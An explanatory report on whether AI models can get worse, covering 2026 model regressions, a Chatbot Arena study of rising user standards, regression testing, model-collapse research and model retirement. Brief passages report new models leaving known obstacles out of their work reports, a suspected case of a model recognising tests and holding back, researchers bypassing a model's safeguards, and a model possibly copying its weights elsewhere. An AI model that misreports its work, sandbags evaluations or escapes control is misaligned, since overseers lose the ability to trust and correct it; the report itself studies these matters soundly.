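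In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most advanced model, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits its users set. Withholding a disappointing model protects users from a decline, but all they see is the lack of a release.

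OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports mixed results. Zvi, who quotes from it on his blog thezvi, highlights a very large improvement on a test of how quickly the model can train a small language model to a given accuracy. But OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models would refuse, but this only partly made up for the loss.

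Scores on one group of biology tests also fell slightly. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Zvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and held back. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than its predecessor. If he is right, a lower score need not mean that the model is less capable. But an ordinary trade-off in training could also produce mixed results, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

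A published score can also change while the model stays the same. In September OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the original test incorrectly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes a dispute over other figures for the same model. OpenAI said in its announcement that each score was the highest at any effort level, so a user who keeps the default may get a worse result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests.

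OpenAI and Anthropic attributed these declines mostly to choices about what to reward or how long a model should work, and to faults in the surrounding software. None of their explanations involved model collapse, the loss of quality from repeatedly training on AI output.

### Can users tell when a model gets worse?

Claude Code's users noticed a decline before Anthropic could confirm it, but people also complain about models that have not changed. Late in 2023, many users said that GPT-4 had become lazy, leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. In January 2024, it released a new version intended to reduce the laziness. Users had therefore identified a real weakness, but they may have been wrong about when it appeared.

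One explanation is that people come to expect more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that should not have changed, either because they were dated snapshots or because their developers had published the weights. This left 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

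For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period. In a simpler comparison of the 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, the share also rose for every pair, going from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The ranking of the models did not show the same change. When voters chose one answer over the other in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. The estimate rules out a change of more than about 2 points in either direction over the period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less stable in 2023, but the data include few votes from those months. If the models had secretly got worse at different rates, or if voters had stopped paying attention, the stronger model's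 share would probably have changed.

Chen and colleagues then looked for other reasons why the verdicts might have become harsher.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | Remaining rise, in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Adjusted for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| People asked harder questions | Used only easy English requests with a single turn | 1.30 |
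| Providers ran the same models differently | Used only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Compared votes only between changes to the page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different people were voting | Compared each voter with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |

New visitors also became harsher. The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points a month. These visitors had not become stricter by voting on Arena, so they probably arrived with higher standards. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards change slowly.

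Over the same period the models improved greatly. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. On average, voters' standards rose about as fast, so they rejected both answers about as often, 19.4 per cent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024.

The study's evidence is weakest on whether changes in the questions explain the rise. The log contains no text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical requests. The closest they could get was to look at requests labelled in the log as recurring often. Among these, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96 it could be zero. However, the recorded features of the requests explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in votes, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. Unrecorded features would have to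 matter far more than the recorded ones to account for the rise.

The log also identifies voters by their network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and one person may appear as several voters. Arena's visitors are unusually interested in AI, so ordinary users may behave differently. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising since. Chen and colleagues also cannot tell whether voters demanded more or became better at spotting mistakes. In the second case, the later verdicts would be more accurate.

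Complaints are useful evidence, but their number does not measure quality. If standards rise by a point or two a month, that can explain a gradual increase in dissatisfaction but not a sudden surge within a few days. Complaints about a specific fault, such as Claude forgetting what it had just decided, are better evidence than a general feeling that a model has become stupid. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its trial, so a lack of complaints does not show that nothing is wrong.

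### How to test for a decline

A business that relies on a hosted model can check for itself whether the model has become worse. It needs a fixed set of questions from its own work, with known correct answers, and it should keep them private so that no developer can train on them. It should also save the exact wording of each request, the settings and the scoring rule. If another AI model marks the answers, that model has to stay the same too.

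The business should put these questions to both the product its staff use and a snapshot selected by its full name. If only the product's score falls, the product has probably changed. If both scores fall, the cause is more likely to be the scoring, the business's own software or a fault on the provider's servers. An ordinary model name can cover two versions at once. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, its programming tool Codex kept using the July version of GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two versions only by month.

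A snapshot is not a perfect reference either, because a provider can change the instructions or limits around it, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the length of each model's answers had changed. A model with open weights is a stricter reference if the business runs it on its own computers with fixed settings.

A test with few questions can easily miss a small decline. Suppose a product used to answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and now answers 76 per cent. With 100 questions for each version, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the test would detect the real fall of 4 points only about one time in ten.

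A common standard is to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. If the business draws a new random sample of questions for each version, the number it needs for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,680

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two standards just mentioned. The middle part measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.04 is the fall the business wants to detect. Since that number is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many questions. Detecting a fall of 3 points from 80 per cent would take about 2,900 questions per version, so a company with smaller tests could easily miss a fall of that size.

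Asking both versions the same questions is much more efficient, because a hard question is then hard for both. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a change. If these make up a fraction d of the set, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.04²) / 0.04²

For example, only the old version might be right on 7 per cent of the questions, and only the new version on another 3 per cent. Then d is 0.10 and the business needs about 480 questions. If d is 0.20, the business needs about 970. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d would be 0.344 and the business would again need 1,680.

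The business also has to allow for randomness, since a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. For example, a model might always get 70 per cent of the questions right, always get 10 per cent wrong and have an even chance on the remaining 20 per cent. It would score 80 per cent on average, but two runs of the unchanged model would disagree on about 10 per cent of the questions. With 500 questions, the difference between the scores of two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Averaging five runs of each version reduces this to 0.6 points. However, repeated runs cannot make up for a set of questions that is too small or too narrow to represent the work.

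Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A business that tests an unchanged product every week, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, should expect two or three a year. Before complaining to the provider, it should repeat the test to see whether the fall in performance recurs.

The test also has to resemble the way people use the product. Testing through Anthropic's API in the spring of 2026 would not have revealed any of the three problems with Claude Code, because the problems arose in the product layer. Testing in new Claude Code sessions could have revealed the lower effort and the instruction about length, but not the deletion bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as its customers.

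## Does training on AI output make later models worse?

Model collapse is probably the best-known reason for expecting future models to be worse than today's, though it played no part in the declines that OpenAI and Anthropic explained. People put AI text on the web and developers train new models on web text, so each generation of models could pick up the errors of the last and add its own. Mathematicians have proved that this ruins a model under certain conditions. Researchers disagree mainly about whether developers work under similar conditions.

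### How rare things disappear

Suppose one web page in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 pages picked at random. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the model never writes about the disease, and a second model trained only on the first one's output can't learn about it either. Chance can also make a rare topic more common for a while, but a topic that disappears can't return. If each new model trains only on the previous one's output, and this continues long enough, only one topic is left.

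*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of sampling error as the main cause of collapse. A model that is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, can also contribute, as can an imperfect training procedure. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that programs that generate text often favour the most likely words, so even a perfect model's output would contain too little unusual text.

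The loss can be slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied a very simple model of word frequencies in which each generation learns only from the previous one's output. A word that occurs m times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/k). This guarantees a word that occurs 10 times only about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations, while a word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to last that long.

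### A bell curve that gets narrower

The standard mathematical example replaces text with numbers that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ². "Training" a model means calculating the mean and variance of n of these numbers. The model then generates n new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and the next model learns from those.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. It tends to come out too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Their squared distance from the true mean averages σ². The sample mean itself misses the true mean by a squared distance that averages σ²/n, and this is the part that the estimate leaves out:

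expected variance after one generation = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

Each later generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t generations it is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t.

| Numbers per generation | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The expected variance halves after about 0.69n generations, so a large sample delays the collapse for a long time.

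Statisticians can correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the actual variance still shrinks to zero. A simpler process shows how both can be true. Suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half in each generation. Its average across runs never changes, but a rise followed by a fall leaves only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original. Over many generations, the variance therefore shrinks in almost every run, while in a few it grows so large that the average stays the same.

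Models trained only on synthetic data can stay close to the truth if each generation uses enough data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that, when estimating a mean from data with a variance of 1, each generation adds an error of 1 divided by its sample size. If the sample doubles each generation, the total error never exceeds twice that of the first model. If the sample grows only in proportion to the number of generations, the error increases slowly but without limit.

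### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is small at 125 million weights. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every passage in the collection, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this up to generation 9. They ran the whole experiment five times.

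They measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles, which means it was then about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations saw none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance worsened only slightly. In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers, and the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

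Even the later models in the famous jackrabbit experiment were much better at Wikipedia text than OPT-125m had been before it was trained on any. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, and this probably made the text lose variety faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in a 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model.

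### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Developers can keep their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of replacing old data with AI output and of adding AI output to it. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next model did worse on stories it had not seen, but when the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

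The growing amount of data does not explain this by itself. Models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so "real" data here means only the data the experiment started with.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose each generation contributes T data points with d inputs and random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error is then E = σ²d/(T − d − 1). If new data replace the old, the error of the nth model is E × n. If new data join the old, it is:

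E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The nth batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the model 1/n as far as the first batch's did and adds 1/n² as much squared error. However many batches are added, the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the squared error from the first batch.

| Generation | Error if new data replace the old | Error with only synthetic data, but more each time | Error if synthetic data join the real data |
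|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Upper limit | None | None | 1.64 |

(All errors are multiples of E.)

This guarantee is modest. The hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first, yet its error is 63 per cent larger. If all the data had been real, its error would have been less than a hundredth of E. Keeping the old data prevents a collapse here, but adding synthetic data still makes the model less accurate than training on the original real data alone.

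In the researchers' other experiments, a model of the shapes of drug molecules held steady for eight generations when they added data. But a model of human faces still got slightly worse with each generation, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

### What later work disputes

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents the main challenge to the idea that adding data solves the problem. It considers training data in which a fixed share, p, is synthetic and differs from the real data in some consistent way. In linear regression, even with unlimited data, the error can't fall below roughly p² times the mismatch between the two kinds of data. The paper concludes that as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

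Under the formula, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch with 1 per cent synthetic data and one hundredth with 10 per cent, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A model that reaches the floor has stopped improving, but it hasn't got worse. A developer who used mostly unfiltered synthetic data would have more reason to worry, since at 50 per cent the floor is a quarter of the mismatch.

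The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams looked at the same chart, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this a collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data will avoid runaway error but lose some rare material. Two of them had also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so they are not neutral, though their warning about rare material does not favour their own side.

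Papers from 2026 have not settled whether training on AI output makes later models worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replace real data, but argues that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) goes further, concluding that in the Gaussian case collapse can be avoided even as real data vanish. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then "nearly impossible". The claim about recovery seems too strong, because a developer who has kept the old data can train a new model from scratch.

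The more useful recent work looks at which abilities suffer. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on school mathematics. The model tended to get better at skills it was already good at and worse at those it was weak in. An average score could hide this completely. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays a similar concern that languages with little written material may suffer earlier and more severely than English.

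### How much of the web is AI text?

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an estimate that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The real figure is far lower. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a detector called Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. In the July 2026 crawl, the detector found signs of AI authorship on 35 per cent of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Across pages of all ages, the share was almost 10 per cent, according to TechRadar's *The death of the human web*.

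The gap between those two numbers shows that AI text has so far been added to the old web without replacing it, which is what Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed. AI text is also unevenly spread. Pew Research Center found signs of it on about 10 per cent of .com pages in 2026, but only about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages.

The search-marketing firm Graphite estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans Do* that AI mainly wrote about half of new articles, a share that is higher than Pew's figure and has barely changed since early 2025. Search Engine Journal says the estimates differ mostly because Graphite counted only articles and lists, while Pew also counted forums and home pages, where people have less use for AI. It adds that both estimates rely on Pangram's technology in some form, so a flaw in that technology could affect both.

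Graphite puts the error rates of its three detectors below 2 per cent. If Pew's detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of human pages and missed 2 per cent of AI pages, a reading of 35 per cent would mean a true share of about 34 per cent. But a reading of 1 per cent could consist entirely of mistakes, so universities and governments may publish hardly any AI text. Detectors don't measure the quality of the text.

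### What developers do about it

Developers filter out repetitive and low-quality web pages before training, whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also have copies of the web from before ChatGPT, although a model trained only on those would have no information about recent events. Some pay for newer human writing, as OpenAI and Google do for posts on Reddit.

Developers also make synthetic data on purpose, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents Nvidia's software for doing so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the training mix as the standard precaution, and warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile.

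AI output does not always make later models worse, and deliberately training on it can work well if someone checks the data. In its 2025 report on the open-weight model Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes using AI to rewrite reliable texts and comparing each version with the original to catch errors. In one test, a model trained once on ten rewritten versions correctly answered 28.9 per cent of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 23.8 per cent for a model trained ten times on the original text.

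About 40 per cent of the main training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic. According to Microsoft, Phi-4 did better than the much larger GPT-4o at competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. But it answered only 3 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 39 per cent. This is what one would expect if models learned common methods well from synthetic data but rare facts badly. However, Phi-4 would have retained fewer facts in any case because it is small.

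### Could developers run out of human text?

If the supply of new human text runs out, developers will have to rely more on synthetic data. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI predicted that language models would probably use up the stock of high-quality text by 2026. In 2024 they revised this to between 2026 and 2032, partly because of evidence that well-filtered web pages could be as useful as books and edited articles. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues quote only the top of this range.

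Published training set sizes are well below that. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, some of them synthetic. If data sets kept growing 2.4-fold each year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. This is a rough calculation from two models by different companies, but the date falls within Villalobos's range.

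Running out of new text would not make existing data worse. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on an equal amount of new text, but the benefit faded with further repetition. A shortage of text could therefore slow or stop improvement, as shortages of chips and electricity could, but it is not a reason to expect models to get worse.

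Reinforcement learning reduces dependence on human text for some tasks. The model tries many answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition through this method, without copying people's worked solutions. The checker supplies information from outside the model, which is missing when a model learns only from its own output.

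This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether an essay is wise or an account of an obscure village is accurate. DeepSeek also began with a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text. Reinforcement learning may reduce variety too. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after such training. After it, the models were more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each.

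### A forecast or a hazard?

Model collapse is best understood as a hazard of careless training. Shumailov, its leading theorist, told Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self Destruct, Experts Warn* that models break down because of "indiscriminate training on synthetic data". The most severe results occur only when developers discard their real data, keep their samples small and check nothing, and no leading developer is known to do this.

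The success of recent models is limited evidence that training on AI output is harmless, because leading developers rarely publish what they train on, and better methods and more computing power could hide some damage from bad data. A fairer test is to train identical models on web pages collected in different years. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did this in 2024 while building a data set called FineWeb. Models trained on the newest pages, which contained more phrases typical of ChatGPT, did better than most models trained on older pages. But the models were small, the tests mostly covered common knowledge, and the web now contains more AI text.

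A developer would probably notice a general collapse before releasing a new model by comparing it with the old one. The developer could more easily miss that the model had lost knowledge of a rare disease or a little-used language, because the tests may not cover it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes estimating this risk from a single generation, early enough to change the data. Someone still has to decide in advance which rare things to look for.

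## Can an existing AI model be lost or withdrawn?

A developer whose new model turns out worse can go back to the old one, provided somebody has kept it. The usual argument that AI cannot go backwards depends mainly on this. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them perfectly. Researchers publish their methods, so other people could rebuild a model that a company lost. Rival laboratories also tend to match a new model within months, so one company's failure would not matter for long.

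Both the argument and the record of lost technologies are more reassuring about language models in general than about any one model. A perfect copy of a model helps only if its holder keeps it and lets people use it, and the holder is not always free to do either. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the resulting models as well as the pictures.

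### How providers withdraw hosted models

Every model a provider keeps running occupies chips. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost of running models rises roughly in line with the number on offer, so the company retires old models to make room for new ones. OpenAI does the same, and its best-known retirement was GPT-4o.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Free users could not choose it, so if that figure includes them, the share among users who could was higher.

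Many who protested cared about the model's manner. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University examined nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the first removal and found that about a third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 per cent as a companion. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions before the second removal. Developers could still reach the basic GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but fans preferred a chattier version, GPT-4o-latest, according to Free Press Journal.

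These users lost a version they preferred, rather than a capability in the usual sense. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5.2, the model most users had moved to, scores 154. But for someone who used GPT-4o for company, its manner was most of what it offered. Only OpenAI has the weights, so users can't run the model themselves.

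OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and retired it from ChatGPT and Codex less than six months later, on 14 October, according to the copy of OpenAI's release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. GPT-5.5 stayed in the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists newer models, mainly GPT-6 and GPT-5.6. Users again lost access to a version of the model, but they lost no obvious capability.

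API customers usually get more time, but their models are eventually shut down too, including the snapshots. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, one of the two versions in the prime-number test. After that shutdown, outsiders can no longer repeat the test. In *Clarification needed*, a customer cites a notice that GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot will shut down on 10 December 2026. Those dates give the GPT-4 snapshot a lifespan of 40 months and the GPT-5 snapshot 16. OpenAI's *Deprecations* warns that preview models may be retired with two weeks' notice, and that safety or compliance concerns can bring a retirement forward.

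### A suspension and a closure

Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model, but only for 19 days. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required the company to keep it from foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the model returned on 1 July. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept the model and everyone else would have lost it, a regional loss like that of the potter's wheel in Britain.

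The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same ones. That claim serves the company's interests, but others could check it. During the suspension, customers could still use older models such as Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 was slightly worse for programmers when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also diverts more harmless requests to Opus 4.8 during ordinary coding. Anthropic had also planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was worried about computing capacity. It then decided to include the model in its more expensive plans from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to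 competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI discontinued its video generator, Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* states that the app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September as the end date for the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also abandoned plans to put video generation into ChatGPT.

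OpenAI therefore no longer offered its customers video generation in any form, although Google, Runway and others still sold it. The company kept the knowledge, and told Engadget that the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world to advance robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI plans to delete users' data permanently, so the most lasting loss may be the videos they did not export in time.

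### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has publicly released. The promise also covers models it uses heavily in-house from then on. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

The promise costs little to keep, since cloud companies charge roughly $25 a month to store a terabyte, about the size of a large model. But customers cannot use stored weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers who ask. The company says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is not committing to do this for every model.

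Anthropic might also have good reasons to break its promise. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should not honour the commitment if a model turns out to be dangerously good at something like designing biological weapons. If Anthropic shut the model down but kept the weights, someone could steal them, or the model itself could copy them elsewhere. A more ordinary risk is that Anthropic fails, which would end the promise.

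### Could someone else rebuild a lost model?

Published accounts of how AI models were built are often incomplete. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data. A few, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models, also release the data and code.

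Even a full description leaves out tacit knowledge. Meta's engineers kept a logbook while training OPT-175B, a much larger relative of the model in the jackrabbit experiment, and later published it. Over about two months, hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times, and they kept changing the settings when training became unstable. Few companies publish records like this. But AI engineers often change employers and take what they know with them, so their knowledge is less likely to be lost than the Fogbank workers' was.

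Rivals have caught up quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which got similar scores in mathematics and programming, and published its weights and an account of the method. But DeepSeek had matched an ability, not reproduced the model. An equally capable rival is little help to a customer who needs the same answers as before or misses GPT-4o's manner.

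Some developers also catch up partly by training their models on a leading model's answers (distillation). Catching up would be harder for them if the leading models were withdrawn before they could do this.

### Open weights as a fallback

Open weights are the best protection against withdrawal. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, then took it down almost immediately because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights, and copies kept circulating.

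According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or by 8 points on its index. That is about the gap between GPT-5, at 150, and GPT-5.5, at 158. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored just under 152 when it came out in April, a level Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

An average like this can hide larger gaps in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some testers may have used outside companies that ran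 the open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

The index also leaves out things that matter to a business, such as the surrounding software, the cost of running the model, and whether the model suits the business's work. On the last point, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and longer tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

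If open models are in fact four to eight months behind closed ones, a customer who lost every closed model tomorrow would go back to roughly the standard of earlier this year. That would be a small loss compared with those of Concorde or Roman pottery. The gap could widen if developers stop releasing their best models openly. Alibaba has released many open models, but it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

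### The hardware for a large open model

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, about as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up 1,050 gigabytes if each weight is one byte. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 14 chips.

| Storage for each weight | Size of the file | 80-gigabyte chips for the weights alone |
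|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2.1 terabytes | 27 |
| One byte | 1.05 terabytes | 14 |
| Half a byte | 0.525 terabytes | 7 |

The model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the one-byte version would need two servers. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 16 of them cost about $420,000 a year. A big company can afford this, but a single user can't, so most people would pay a hosting company to run the model. They would depend on a provider again, although they could switch to another one that runs the same weights.

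Storing the weights less precisely saves memory but usually lowers quality somewhat. A smaller model also saves memory. One with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models' performance within a year. Someone who switched to a model on a single graphics card would therefore have gone back up to a year in benchmark performance, but would no longer have needed anyone's permission to keep using it.

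### What a long chip shortage would remove first

Weights don't wear out, but chips do. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how fast. In 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted the work about 200 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the annual rate of loss would be:

200/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 8 per cent

Without replacements, about 66 per cent of the chips would be left after five years and 43 per cent after ten. The loss could be smaller, because engineers can fix some faults by restarting or repairing a machine, or larger if chips fail more often as they age.

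Replacement chips come from very few places. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. A war or blockade could therefore interrupt supply for years, because other countries could not quickly build replacement factories.

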